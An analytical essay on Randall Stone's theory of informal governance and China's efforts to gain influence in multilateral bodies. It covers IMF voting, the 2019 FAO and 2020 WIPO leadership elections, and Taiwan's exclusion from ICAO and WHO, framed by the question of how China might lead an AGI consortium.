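# How China seeks influence inside multilateral institutions, and what that suggests about a China-led AGI consortium

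## Informal governance theory and what it predicts

States set up international organizations, usually by treaty, to do work that no state can easily do alone, such as lending to governments in crisis, agreeing on technical standards and settling trade disputes. Each organization has written rules about who decides. Informal governance is influence over its decisions through unwritten practices, such as access to staff, agendas and information, rather than formal votes. The fullest theory of it is in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), by Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester. Stone argued that powerful states give up formal votes but keep an informal ability to take over when something they badly want is at stake. He based this mainly on how the United States behaved in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign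 bills.

China is a new case for the theory. Its government has campaigned for the top posts at UN agencies, worked through technical standards bodies and become the largest shareholder of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). In July 2026 it added its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), created by a treaty signed in Shanghai. Some proposals also call for an AGI consortium, in which several states would jointly build and control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. Guessing how China would behave at the head of such a consortium requires an account of how leading states generally behave and some check on whether China behaves that way.

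### How international organizations decide

The simplest voting rule is one state, one vote. The UN General Assembly uses it, and so do most of the UN's specialized agencies, which are 15 autonomous organizations with their own members, budgets and heads, linked to the UN by formal agreements. In the Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. A large state that wants to win an election under this rule needs the votes of many small states.

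In the IMF and the World Bank, a member's votes depend on its financial contribution. Each IMF member has a quota, which works rather like a shareholding and carries voting rights. The most important decisions need a supermajority, a threshold above one half, so even a modest share can give a member a veto. The IMF's charter requires 85 percent of the votes to change quotas, so a member with more than 15 percent has a blocking share, meaning it can stop a change alone but cannot pass one alone.

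Multilateral institutions often decide by consensus instead of voting. The chair checks whether anyone objects, and if no one does, the decision stands. The World Trade Organization (WTO) runs almost entirely this way. In effect, the IMF's Executive Board, where directors representing the member states approve loans, does too. CEPR's *The IMF's Lost Influence in the 21st Century and Its Implications* cites an executive director's count of 12 formal votes in the last 2,000 funding decisions. CEPR is a Washington think tank and a critic of the Fund, but the figure fits what others report about the Board. In *Informal governance in international organizations*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Stone (2013) argues that if members are not trying to assemble a winning majority, a model of majority voting cannot show how much influence a powerful country has.

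Between meetings, an organization's permanent staff, the secretariat, does the work under an executive head whom the members elect or appoint. The head usually has a large say in what reaches the members, in what form, and who on the staff prepares it. The IMF, as described in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008), shows how much influence this can give the head. The managing director chairs the Executive Board. Staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government, and the Board can then approve or refuse the finished package but not amend it. In principle, the managing director can therefore choose whichever package he or she likes best among those the Board would accept. The directors also do not see two key documents, the brief that sets how far the staff may give way in a negotiation and the report that the staff write when they return. Directors told Stone that they never asked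 for these papers and would not expect to get them. There is a sensible reason for the secrecy, since a director who knew the staff's bottom line could pass it to the borrower. But it also means that most member states approve loans without having seen how the staff arrived at them.

### The bargain

*Informality in global governance an introduction* (Abbott and Biersteker 2024) distinguishes informal organizations from informal practices inside formal organizations and from informal groupings that operate around them. Stone's theory is mostly about practices inside formal organizations, though groupings such as the G-7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, play a smaller part.

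Stone proposed that formal and informal rules both govern the IMF. In ordinary times the formal rules apply and the staff have wide discretion. Occasionally the leading state, meaning the member with the most power whatever its formal vote, takes temporary control. Stone was dissatisfied with two popular accounts of the IMF. Some critics see a bureaucracy that governments no longer control, which doesn't explain why governments keep giving it so much authority. Others see a tool of American policy, which makes it hard to explain why weak states join or why Europe and Japan tolerate it.

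The 2013 version distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results by going outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the executive head, though this has drawbacks. Structural power comes from having an attractive outside option, which is something the state can achieve alone or elsewhere. Using it would hurt the other members, so it can matter even if the state never uses it, and Stone thinks the skill lies in not needing to use it.

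A weak state can credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage it, but a state with a good outside option cannot, because the others can see that it would do better to leave. The members therefore strike an unwritten bargain. The leading state accepts fewer formal votes than its power would command, which gives the others an outsized say in ordinary business. Because the others want it to stay, they tolerate an occasional override in return, in which the leading state uses informal influence to get an outcome that the normal rules would not have produced.

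The leading state limits its overrides because other members can leave, stop paying or stop taking the organization seriously. Stone defines legitimacy as voluntary participation. An organization is legitimate as long as its members expect to gain from belonging, given both its written and unwritten rules. Too many overrides erode that legitimacy, and once members withdraw their support, the leading state is left controlling an organization of little use.

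The following example uses invented numbers and greatly simplifies Stone's formal model. Suppose an organization makes ten decisions a year. Under the normal rules, the leading state gains 3 points from each of eight ordinary decisions but loses 10 on each of the two that touch its vital interests. The other members, as a group, gain 3 points from every decision. If the leading state overrides the rules, it gains 4 points on an ordinary decision and 3 on a vital one, while the other members lose 2 in either case. If the organization breaks up, the leading state can get 20 points a year by itself and the others can get 14.

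| Overrides in the year | Leading state's points | Other members' points | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 30 | The leading state leaves |
| 1 | 17 | 25 | The leading state leaves |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | Everyone stays |
| 3 | 31 | 15 | Everyone stays, narrowly |
| 4 | 32 | 10 | The other members leave |

Two overrides lower the other members' payoff by 10 points a year, but they accept this because they get 20 points with the leading state and would get only 14 without it. If the leading state's outside option fell from 20 to 10, one override would be enough to keep it in, and the others would have no reason to tolerate a second. The number of overrides they tolerate therefore depends on the leading state's outside option, but it also depends on their own alternatives. If a rival organization raised the value of those alternatives from 14 to 22, the others would accept at most one override.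 The leading state, with its original outside option of 20, would still need two, so no agreement would be possible.

The third override causes trouble because it gains the leading state only one extra point and puts the others within one point of leaving. Stone argues that members design organizations to penalize overrides, usually through bad publicity. With a penalty of 2 points per override, the leading state will still act on its two vital matters, where it gains 13 points each time, but it will drop the third. The penalty cannot be too high, because at 6 points per override the leading state would finish the year with 18, less than it could get alone, and would leave.

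The design of an institution therefore matters, especially the kind of authority its members delegate. Informal influence is easy when an executive head has wide discretion and hard when judges decide, because a ruling needs legal reasons and a party that pressures the court looks corrupt. Stone uses this to explain why states gave the IMF much more freedom than the WTO. The IMF's main shareholders broadly agreed on sound economic policy and disagreed only about exceptions. In trade, the conflict of interest is permanent, and weaker states feared that a stronger rival would capture any agency with the power to make rules. Stone also expects informality to shrink as power spreads among states, because once several of them can manipulate the agenda, deeper cooperation requires written and transparent procedures.

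Not all scholars attribute informal practice to power. In the same 2013 journal issue, Mareike Kleine found that governments in the European Union (EU) bend their legislative rules to spare one another political trouble at home, and she saw no sign that states with more resources got more deference. Stone suggests in reply that her cases were routine, low-stakes laws, and that a study of the Eurozone bailouts might have produced a different result. He may be right, but his theory would then explain little about most of what some organizations do.

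### How a minority shareholder gets its way

In 2008 the United States held 17 percent of the votes in the IMF. Stone compares the country to a minority shareholder who controls a company because the other owners do not bother to attend. Most members expect no clash with Washington in most cases, so they do not make the effort. The United States has a larger diplomatic service, better information, the world's reserve currency and the IMF's headquarters in its capital. The secrecy described above also helps it. Other directors knew little about the negotiations, but the American director routinely interviewed the heads of staff missions before and after their trips to Latin America. In the largest cases, including Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea, senior US Treasury officials involved themselves in the details.

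The IMF's evaluation office later gave Stone access to confidential files on six crises between 1995 and 2001: the four countries just named, plus Brazil and Argentina. His published summary, *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, shows how an override works in practice. Ordinary rules limited a loan to 300 percent of the borrower's quota. In an urgent crisis the limit did not apply, and the main shareholders settled the size of the loan informally, usually in a conference call of G-7 deputy finance ministers, with the United States in a central role. Political approval came before the Board met. In some cases Stone found it very hard to reconstruct how the final figure had been reached. He adds, however, that in most of the six cases US preferences did not differ much from those of the other G-7 governments or from the strategy the Fund preferred, which complicates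 a simple account of American control.

### The evidence from the IMF and the World Bank

Stone then tested the theory more broadly, using IMF records of loan conditions, the reforms a borrower promises in return for money, for the 96 countries that had programs between 1992 and 2002. The records sort conditions into 19 categories, and he counted how many applied to a borrower at each review. The average in a given month was six. He used US foreign aid to measure a country's importance to Washington. Recipients of US aid were 39 percent more likely to get a program approved, while aid from other rich countries made no visible difference. More tellingly, the effect of US aid on conditions depended on the borrower's need. Among borrowers with capable governments and heavy exposure to foreign creditors and markets, an increase in US aid of one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference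 within the sample) cut the range of conditions by a third. Among borrowers with little exposure, US aid brought no relief, and in a few cases it was associated with more conditions. Stone argues that a hidden trait of aid recipients is unlikely to explain this pattern, since its effect would have to appear and disappear with the borrower's need. His argument seems right, and the result is the best single piece of quantitative support for the theory.

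Research on the World Bank makes use of the fact that ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among elected members. As *Trading Favors?* (2020) explains, a small country that wins a seat gains a vote that the great powers need, while its need for development money stays the same. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) followed 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected members received more World Bank projects, even after allowing for economic and political factors and for fixed differences between countries and years. The size of the loans did not change. The finding supports the idea of political favour, but it cannot identify who did the favour or how. Kevin Morrison's study of the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, as summarized by Stone, found that developing countries with a seat on the Bank's Executive Board got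 more of that money in the 1980s. This advantage gradually disappeared once formal rules tied the money to staff ratings of each country's performance. The United States and other donors had used their own informal influence to get those rules, by linking their contributions to the change.

This evidence is less secure than its reputation suggests, according to Copelovitch and Powers (2021) in a conference paper, *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* Many studies measure a country's closeness to the United States by how it votes in the UN General Assembly. Between 1981 and 2017, the distance in votes had a correlation of only -0.07 with the size of IMF loans and -0.03 with the strictness of their conditions, both close to zero. When Copelovitch and Powers measured closeness by shared treaties or shared memberships of international organizations instead,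 the American effect changed a good deal and in some models reversed. Average closeness to the Fund's five main shareholders often explained lending as well as closeness to the United States alone did. This finding complicates Stone's 2008 results, because if the other large shareholders wanted the same loan, the United States had little to override. The paper's criticism of UN votes does not affect his results directly, since they rest on aid and UN voting had no detectable effect in his models either.

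Stone has also had to qualify one of his assumptions. In 2008 he expected private firms not to try to influence the Fund, since its normal policies suited them, and he expected American influence to loosen loan conditions. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, later found that borrowers faced more conditions of several kinds when US financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues.

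### Five tests for any leading state

Evidence about leading states other than the United States is thinner. In earlier work on Africa, Stone found that France and Britain intervened at the IMF only for some of their former colonies. When Japan tried to do something similar for Indonesia and Korea, Washington made it back down. Anastassia Obydenkova and Alexander Libman studied the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russia-led organization of former Soviet republics. After controlling for how democratic each member was, they found that the members with the best exit options were the most willing to sign agreements with Moscow, presumably because they had less to fear from getting entangled. This gives some support for applying the theory to an authoritarian leading state, though it concerns the weaker members' choices more than the leader's conduct.

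The theory makes five predictions that apply to any leading state, not just the United States. Scholars have asked similar questions about Japan in the Asian Development Bank, and China now has enough of a record to be studied in the same way.

1. The leading state holds a smaller formal share than its power would command. A state that insists on votes in full proportion to its economic weight, or on more, has not made the trade that Stone describes. Supermajorities complicate the reading. Seventeen percent is a long way from control, but it is above the 15 percent that blocks a change of IMF quotas, so the test has to cover what a state can stop as well as what it can pass. This matters for China's votes in the AIIB.

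2. It exerts control through staff, agenda and information. The signs to look for are early sight of documents, private contact with officials, proposals that are final before the members meet, and the advantages of being the host state, the country where the organization has its headquarters. A friendly secretariat is not enough by itself. Jeffrey Chwieroth found that IMF staff offered larger loans to countries whose economic officials had trained in the same kind of economics departments as they had, and no government needed to ask for that. Good evidence of state control therefore includes some trace of the state: a call, a visit, a draft that changed afterwards.

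3. It keeps override for matters of intense interest. Exceptions should cluster where the leading state's security or wider strategy is involved, and, if it acts on behalf of a client, where the client is in real need. There is an obvious danger of circularity here, since an observer can always decide after the event that whatever a state fought for must have mattered to it. The list of vital interests has to come first, from the state's own earlier statements and conduct.

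4. It shows restraint otherwise. In routine business the staff should follow the organization's own standards, even where the leading state would mildly prefer something else. This is the hardest of the five to observe. IMF management made sure of G-7 support before it took a program to the Board, and officials who anticipate a powerful member's wishes leave no more trace than officials whom it leaves alone. The convincing cases are those where the organization did something that the leading state was known to dislike and suffered no punishment for it.

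5. Its influence grows with its outside option. The better a state can do alone, the more override the others should accept; and if its advantage shrinks, it should have to behave with more care. Stone saw the second half of this coming for the United States. He warned that if a declining leader faced more temptation to intervene, and gave in to it, the organizations would lose legitimacy, and he thought that this had already begun at the IMF and the WTO.

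The theory's most direct opponents dispute its account of the outside option. Copelovitch and Powers argue that America's freedom to act outside the Fund limits its influence inside. The United States can rescue a country with its own loans or with currency lines from its central bank, and the other shareholders often worry that it has turned to the Fund before exhausting these means. Both effects may well be real. Other members have reason to appease a state that could walk away when it objects to something, but when it asks them to spend common money, they can answer that it could spend its own.

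## Campaigns for the top posts of UN agencies: a win at FAO, a defeat at WIPO

In the UN's specialized agencies, either all the members or a smaller council chooses the executive head. The post carries influence, so governments campaign to fill it with their own nationals. China has done this often since the mid-2000s. It has won several of these campaigns and lost several others, and only one of the 15 agencies currently has a Chinese head.

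### Posts, staff and money

The People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, but no Chinese national led a specialized agency until 2006, when one won the top post at the World Health Organization (WHO). A Chinese national headed the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) from 2013 to 2021, and during those years others took charge of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where states agree on standards for communications networks. In *Countering China's U.N. Influence*, Brett Schaefer (2022) counted four agencies under Chinese heads in six of the seven years from 2015 to 2021, more than any other country had. He wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants Washington to resist Chinese influence, but the count is easy to check.

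That was the peak, as the Chinese heads of UNIDO and ICAO finished their terms in 2021 and Houlin Zhao's second term at the ITU ended with 2022, leaving only Qu Dongyu at the FAO. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission that monitors China, keep a list of Chinese nationals in senior international posts. *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), the April 2026 edition of that list, still shows Qu as director-general. It shows no Chinese nationals in the top leadership of the WHO or in the ITU's general secretariat, but it includes several one level down, among them a deputy to the head of UNIDO and an assistant director-general at the International Labor Organization.

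Some important posts never come to a vote. The UN Secretary-General appoints the head of the Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), an in-house think tank and conference organizer, and has chosen a Chinese official every time since 2007. *Mixed report card*, a Lowy Institute study by Courtney Fung and Shing-hon Lam with funding from Australia's defence ministry, quotes a diplomat who called DESA "a Chinese enterprise" that everybody accepts. Western countries have similar but better arrangements. By custom a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank, both UN specialized agencies. An American has run the World Food Programme since the early 1990s, and French, British and American officials have held the main posts in peace and security.

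Fung and Lam counted 482 appointments to executive posts across the UN system between 1971 and September 2022. China had 15 of them, about 3 percent. China and Russia came last among the nine countries compared, which were the five permanent members of the Security Council and four countries seeking permanent seats. The 3 percent figure understates China's recent standing, since China did not get its first such post until 1997, but it is a useful corrective to the headline about four agencies.

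China also has fewer UN staff than its dues would suggest. In 2022 it had nearly 1,600, against more than 5,000 Americans, according to a Financial Times article republished by Swissinfo as *Trump left a power vacuum at the UN. China saw an opportunity*. The same article puts China's share of the UN's regular budget at more than 15 percent and the American share at 22 percent, so the United States owes about one and a half times as much as China but has three times as many staff. The number of Chinese employees has still roughly doubled, from 794 in 2009 to 1,647 in 2023, according to UN data cited in Julian Ryall (2025), *Japan raises its UN presence to counter China's influence*.

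On that measure China has a fair complaint, but the complaint is weaker if all the money counts. China's contribution has grown most in compulsory dues, which its government does not choose. Dues depend mainly on a state's share of world income, so as China's economy grew, its share of the UN system's dues rose from 3 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2020. But dues made up only 28 percent of UN revenue in 2021. Most of the rest was voluntary money that donors had earmarked for particular purposes, of which the United States gave 31.5 percent and China about half of one percent.

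### China's case for its candidates

Chinese state media present the posts as a normal result of the country's growth. CGTN's *The world deserves a Chinese FAO director-general* (2019) argued that they follow from China's larger share of the world economy and larger payments to the UN, and attributed American opposition to fear of a rising power. Members of the Chinese elite quoted by the Lowy Institute similarly called gaining such posts "a natural process" for a country with the right candidates.

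Qu, the FAO candidate, did have strong qualifications. He is a plant scientist with a doctorate from Wageningen University in the Netherlands. He spent eight years as vice president of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences and was vice minister of agriculture in a country of 1.4 billion people. When the candidates took questions from FAO members in April 2019, the American delegation asked Qu how he could guarantee that he would not seek Beijing's approval for his decisions. He replied that he was a professional scientist and "not a typical Chinese official", and that China had to follow the UN Charter and the FAO's rules like everyone else. Devex, a news organization that covers development aid, reports the exchange in *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns*.

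Qu could hardly have given any other answer, and at least one senior Chinese official has contradicted him. Wu Hongbo, a former head of DESA, said that as a Chinese international civil servant he would "undoubtedly defend our country's interests" on matters of national sovereignty and security. UN staff may not take instructions from any government. American officials have quoted such remarks ever since, and these remarks are a better argument against Chinese candidates than their nationality is.

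### The FAO election of 2019

The FAO, based in Rome, leads international work on food and farming. Its eight directors-general before 2019 included two Americans, a Briton and a Dutchman, but no Chinese nationals. Under the rules for choosing the ninth, each country had one vote, the ballot was secret, and a candidate needed a simple majority to win (FAO, 2019).

Five governments nominated candidates. Cameroon's candidate withdrew in March and India's on 13 June, ten days before the vote. The remaining candidates were Qu; Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle, a French agronomist supported by the European Union; and Davit Kirvalidze, a former agriculture minister of Georgia supported by the United States.

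Washington treated the election as a contest with China from the start. *Outfoxed and Outgunned* (Lynch and Gramer, 2019), a Foreign Policy investigation, describes a meeting that January at which Kevin Moley, the State Department official responsible for international organizations, told American diplomats to do everything they could to thwart Beijing's ambitions. He named the FAO as an early test. Devex obtained an unofficial paper that the United States circulated to members before the vote. The paper stated its primary objective as "to beat the Chinese candidate" and advised members to back whichever of the other two candidates was better placed in a given round.

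Qu won in the first round with 108 of the 191 votes, 12 more than the 96 he needed for a majority. Geslain-Lanéelle received 71 and Kirvalidze 12. The two Western-backed candidates had 83 votes between them, so the split between Washington and Brussels did not by itself cost them the election, although a single opponent with wider appeal might have done better than both.

### Why the voting rule rewards a broad coalition

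Members of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies, provide about three-quarters of the FAO's money but have fewer than 40 votes, while developing countries have well over 100. Developing countries' main caucus at the UN is the Group of 77 (G77), which despite its name has more than 130 members and often acts jointly with China. Qu Dongyu of China ran for Director-General with the group's "full endorsement", according to G77 & China's *Dr Qu Dongyu of China elected Director-General* (2019). Hilary Clarke, in the South China Morning Post, credits his victory largely to African and Latin American governments.

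Even a very small or very poor state can have a vote in this system. When the 2019 Conference opened, ten members had lost their voting rights because they were more than two years behind with their dues, and the Conference restored the rights of all ten. One of them, Liberia, owed about $8,000 plus €6,000, according to the official report by the FAO (2019). The best way to win under such rules is to spend years building good relations with many governments, as China has through trade, loans and the Belt and Road Initiative, its worldwide program of infrastructure projects.

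Secret ballots strengthen the case for a coalition. A government can accept a loan from China, listen to the American ambassador and then vote for whomever it likes. Buying votes one at a time is therefore unreliable, because a powerful state can't tell which countries to reward or punish. A public endorsement by a regional group or the G77 is more useful, since it gives each member a reason to vote the same way even when nobody can check its ballot.

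The G77 endorsed Qu, but many of its members evidently felt free to vote against him. Almost every FAO member voted in 2019, and Qu got only 108 votes. If the G77 had roughly its present membership then, about 20 of its members must have voted against him, and more if any country outside the group supported him.

Keeping a vote secret is also partly a government's own choice. ANSA's *Italy voted for French candidate* (2019) reports that, according to Italian officials speaking after the election, Rome had told both France and China in advance how it would vote, and Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte had then confirmed to President Emmanuel Macron that the vote would go to the French candidate. Italy was in a position to be frank with China, but a poorer country might find it harder to refuse to answer if a large creditor asked how it would vote.

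### The allegations

China's critics say that it did more than build a coalition, and allege that it forgave Cameroon's debt in return for the withdrawal of Cameroon's candidate. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) notes that China forgave the debt a month before Cameroon withdrew. The timing is suggestive, but China regularly writes off loans to African governments, and the dates alone do not establish a bargain.

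If there was a bargain, it mattered more than any other alleged pressure because it removed the only African candidate, Médi Moungui of Cameroon. Once he and India's Ramesh Chand had withdrawn, Qu was the only candidate left from the G77 countries and China, so the group could unite behind him. It is harder to argue that China bought India's withdrawal, since the two countries are rivals. An FAO source told Devex that the decision seemed to have come from the Indian prime minister, not from the campaign.

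American officials also claimed that China had threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay unless they supported Qu. Lam and Fung attribute this only to the officials, whose government was openly trying to defeat him. The claim may still be true, since China was a very large buyer of South American farm products and could have made such a threat. But without those three votes Qu would still have had 105, nine more than he needed. For threats and favours to explain the result, they would have had to win over at least 13 countries that would otherwise have voted for someone else. A Nature editorial published before the vote cited reports that China was also using Belt and Road investments to win support, which would add to the number of countries it influenced, though it is hard to say by how many. The French side lobbied hard too. The same FAO source said that France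 and the EU had sent a large group of staff to Rome to work for Geslain-Lanéelle.

The most serious charge is that China pressed developing countries for evidence of how they had voted, according to diplomatic sources cited in The Diplomat's *Trouble at the UN* (2022). A photograph of the ballot paper would be the obvious evidence, and Western delegations had raised concerns about phones before the vote. If the charge is true, China was trying to remove the ballot secrecy that makes vote-buying unreliable.

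FAO's *Procedimientos de votación de conformidad con el párrafo 10 del artículo XII* (2019), a paper for its legal committee, describes a decision just before the election to ban phones, cameras and smartwatches from the voting area. Delegates were to leave them in a basket and show the tellers that they were carrying none. The paper also reports that one delegate held up his completed ballot in front of the whole hall. The Conference noted that he had broken the rule on secrecy but agreed that the vote was still valid. The paper does not identify his country or his choice. It also does not confirm that anyone took a photograph, and a delegate who did so would have had to get a device past the tellers.

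The later dispute over voting rules makes the charge somewhat more plausible. Western states asked for stricter rules, and in October 2019 the legal committee, whose seven members included an American and a Spaniard, called for a wider study that would include ways to enforce them. According to The Diplomat, China and like-minded states objected, arguing that a state has a sovereign right to photograph its ballot paper. It's hard to see why a government would defend that right unless it saw some use for the photographs, though this doesn't prove what China asked for in 2019.

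The argument lasted more than three years and took thirteen rounds of informal consultation. It produced FAO's *Draft Voluntary Code of Conduct for Voting procedures under Rule XII* (2023), which went to the Conference for approval in July 2023. Western governments got a written text, but on terms that the states resisting them could accept. The legal committee's 2019 paper had proposed that devices "not be allowed" in the voting area, whereas in the 2023 text voters "should best leave" them outside. The code also lists sovereignty among its general principles. It is not legally binding and sets no penalty for member states that ignore it, although FAO employees can face disciplinary action for breaches of impartiality or confidentiality.

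At the same Conference, Qu won a second term with 168 of 182 votes. No government, Western or otherwise, nominated a rival.

### The WIPO election of 2020

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), in Geneva, administers international treaties on patents, trademarks and copyright. In March 2020 it needed a new director-general, and China nominated Wang Binying. She was an even stronger candidate on paper than Qu had been. She had worked at WIPO since 1992 and been a deputy director-general since 2009, and her country had filed almost half of the world's patent applications in 2018, according to Lam and Fung.

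The United States and the EU objected that China protected other people's intellectual property poorly. The United States was also better organized after the defeat in Rome. The State Department had created a special envoy post whose duties included "countering the malign influences" of China in the UN system, and the administration reportedly ran a diplomatic campaign for its preferred candidate. China, in turn, was reportedly offering investment and jobs in return for votes. Wang lost to Daren Tang of Singapore, whom many Western countries supported. She kept her post as deputy and still held it in April 2026.

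WIPO's electorate was in practice smaller than the FAO's. Under its founding convention, a Coordination Committee of only some member states nominates a single candidate, whom the General Assembly of all members then appoints, so the contest takes place in the committee. A smaller electorate weakens the advantage of a large coalition of small states, many of which have no seat on the committee, and gives a rival campaign fewer capitals to visit.

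But this can't be the whole explanation, because a council of only 36 states appoints ICAO's secretary general, and it chose Fang Liu of China in 2015. The choice of opponent probably mattered more. At the FAO, the United States had backed a Georgian who got 12 votes, while its European allies backed a Frenchwoman. At WIPO, many of these countries backed an Asian candidate from a G77 country, so a developing country could vote against China without voting for a Western candidate. If the reports of Chinese inducements were accurate, the inducements were not enough to win the WIPO post.

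China had lost before, too. The main results since 2017 look like this:

| Year | Post | Chinese candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Head of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency | Withdrew after losing in the third round |
| 2019 | Head of the FAO | Won in the first round |
| 2019 | Head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime | The Secretary-General appointed an Egyptian instead |
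| 2020 | Head of WIPO | Lost to the Singaporean candidate |
| 2023 | Head of the FAO | Won a second term unopposed |

China's candidate to lead the UN Office on Drugs and Crime was Andy Tsang, a former Hong Kong police chief, and that background may have hurt his chances. The results of these campaigns suggest that China can win when its candidate is credible and its opponents are divided, but loses fairly often otherwise.

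### The ITU, the American withdrawals and the next elections

When Houlin Zhao's term at the ITU ended in 2022, China had no candidate to succeed him. The candidates were Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, and Rashid Ismailov, a Russian who had once been an executive at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Two weeks before the conference opened, Schaefer thought that Ismailov would continue Zhao's work on China's behalf and that an American victory was "by no means assured", but Bogdan-Martin won.

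More than the top post is at stake there. An EU official told the Financial Times that China had helped people close to it, mostly Africans, into other high positions. The official's example was Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, who runs the ITU's development bureau and, by this account, had strong Chinese support. This is one official's claim, and the ITU declined to comment on elections. If it is right, China has found an easier way to gain influence than winning headships for its own nationals, and one that would not show up in a list of Chinese officials. In June 2025 China also won the right to host the ITU's 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai, despite a late American challenge.

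The United States has meanwhile been leaving UN bodies, as it did in the 1990s, when it and Australia pulled out of UNIDO. China stayed, and from 2013 a Chinese official ran the agency for eight years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the WHO, and in July his administration announced that it would leave UNESCO. China pledged $500 million to the WHO over five years, part of which is expected to come with places for Chinese technical and advisory staff. Western diplomats told the Financial Times that they had seen a new Chinese push for posts and influence since the American retreat began. European officials have started to coordinate votes and candidates among Western governments, as Washington used to do.

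These diplomats have an interest in raising the alarm, but some of the appointments are on record. In 2025 Chinese nationals became the senior UN representatives in Botswana and the Maldives, and another became the UN's special envoy to the Horn of Africa. Xu Haoliang, the second-ranking official at the UN Development Programme, ran it as acting head from June to December. None of them had to win an election among member states. China may be finding appointed posts easier to get now that its candidates for elected posts attract organized opposition. Asked about such posts, the UN told the newspaper that every member state tries to exert influence and that this was "simply a fact of life".

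Stone argues that a leading state's ability to leave an organization is a source of power within it. The withdrawals somewhat weaken that argument. A threat to leave can win concessions while the other members still hope to prevent the departure, but a state that has left has no vote and no delegation to lobby for a candidate. Losing the vote hardly matters when each state has only one, but the difference between the American campaigns of 2019 and 2020 suggests that losing the diplomatic effort does matter.

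Two upcoming elections will show how much has changed. ITU members will elect their leaders in November 2026 at the plenipotentiary conference, the union's highest body. The FAO will hold its election in 2027, when Qu's second term ends. His predecessor had to leave after two terms, but according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune (2024), the FAO's Council was due to discuss a proposal from Qu in December 2024 to extend his own time in office. If Qu leaves on schedule and no Chinese candidate wins the top post at another agency first, then for the first time in about twenty years no Chinese national will head a UN specialized agency.

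## Chinese heads in office: ICAO, Taiwan and FAO

Critics who say that Chinese heads serve Beijing once in office usually cite Fang Liu and Qu Dongyu. Liu was secretary general of ICAO, which sets standards for air travel, from 2015 to 2021. Her critics say that she kept Taiwan out of ICAO, let her staff silence people who objected, and shelved an inquiry into a hack linked to China. Qu has been director-general of the FAO since August 2019, and his critics say that he runs it partly for Beijing's benefit. The charge about Taiwan is the easiest to test, because the WHO faced the same question under more than one head.

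### Taiwan at the aviation assembly

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as part of its territory. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which recognized the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, whose government had moved to Taiwan after losing the mainland in the civil war. Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since then. This is a practical problem for aviation as well as a political one, because the airspace Taipei manages handled more than 1.6 million flights in 2024, according to Daily Tribune's *Taiwan for ICAO* (2025), an appeal for the island's inclusion.

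In September 2013, two years before Liu took office, a Taiwanese delegation attended ICAO's assembly for the first time in 42 years, as guests from "Chinese Taipei". According to Taipei Times (2013), the United States had wanted Taiwan to attend as an observer, but China objected and suggested guest status instead, which everyone accepted. Roberto Kobeh González, the president of ICAO's Council, sent the invitation and told Taiwanese reporters that he had done so "at the suggestion of the government of China". A spokesman in Beijing said the arrangement reflected China's goodwill towards its Taiwanese compatriots.

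ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its next assembly, in 2016. Tsai Ing-wen had become Taiwan's president that May. Her Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) traditionally favours independence, and China had suspended official contacts with her government. ICAO's communications chief, Anthony Philbin, told Reuters that the agency followed the UN's "One China" policy and that nobody had made arrangements for Taiwan this time (ABS-CBN, *UN aviation agency snubs Taiwan amid impasse with China*). ICAO officials also said that they had invited Taiwan in 2013 only because China had asked them to, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that any arrangement for Taiwan in an international organization had to rest on the principle that Taiwan is part of China, known as the one-China principle, according to the state newspaper China Daily (2016).

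Liu was in charge by then, but ICAO's staff had taken much the same line before she took over. In 2013 they at first rejected every Taiwanese journalist who applied to cover the assembly, and relented only after China had asked for Taiwan to be invited, according to CPJ's *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly*. At that assembly an ICAO consultant told Taiwanese reporters that Taiwan should send its aviation data to the agency through China. The Council's president had issued the 2013 invitation, so it was not up to Liu, as secretary general, to repeat it in 2016. Taiwan was still absent from the 2025 assembly, four years after Juan Carlos Salazar succeeded Liu.

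### The same question at the WHO

The WHO is a better test because Margaret Chan, its head from Hong Kong, invited Taiwan for years and then stopped. She invited Taiwan's health ministry to observe the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, every year from 2009 to 2016, but not in 2017, her last year in the job. According to Fox News, a WHO official, Tim Armstrong, told reporters that the earlier "cross-strait understanding" was absent that year. He denied that President Xi Jinping's visit to the WHO that January had anything to do with it. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of Ethiopia, has not invited Taiwan either.

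| Meeting | Head of the agency | Party governing Taiwan when invitations went out | Taiwan's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2009–2016 | Margaret Chan (Hong Kong) | Nationalists | Observer |
| WHO, 2017 | Margaret Chan (Hong Kong) | DPP | Not invited |
| WHO, 2018–2026 | Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus (Ethiopia) | DPP | Not invited |
| ICAO, 2013 | Liu's predecessor | Nationalists | Guest |
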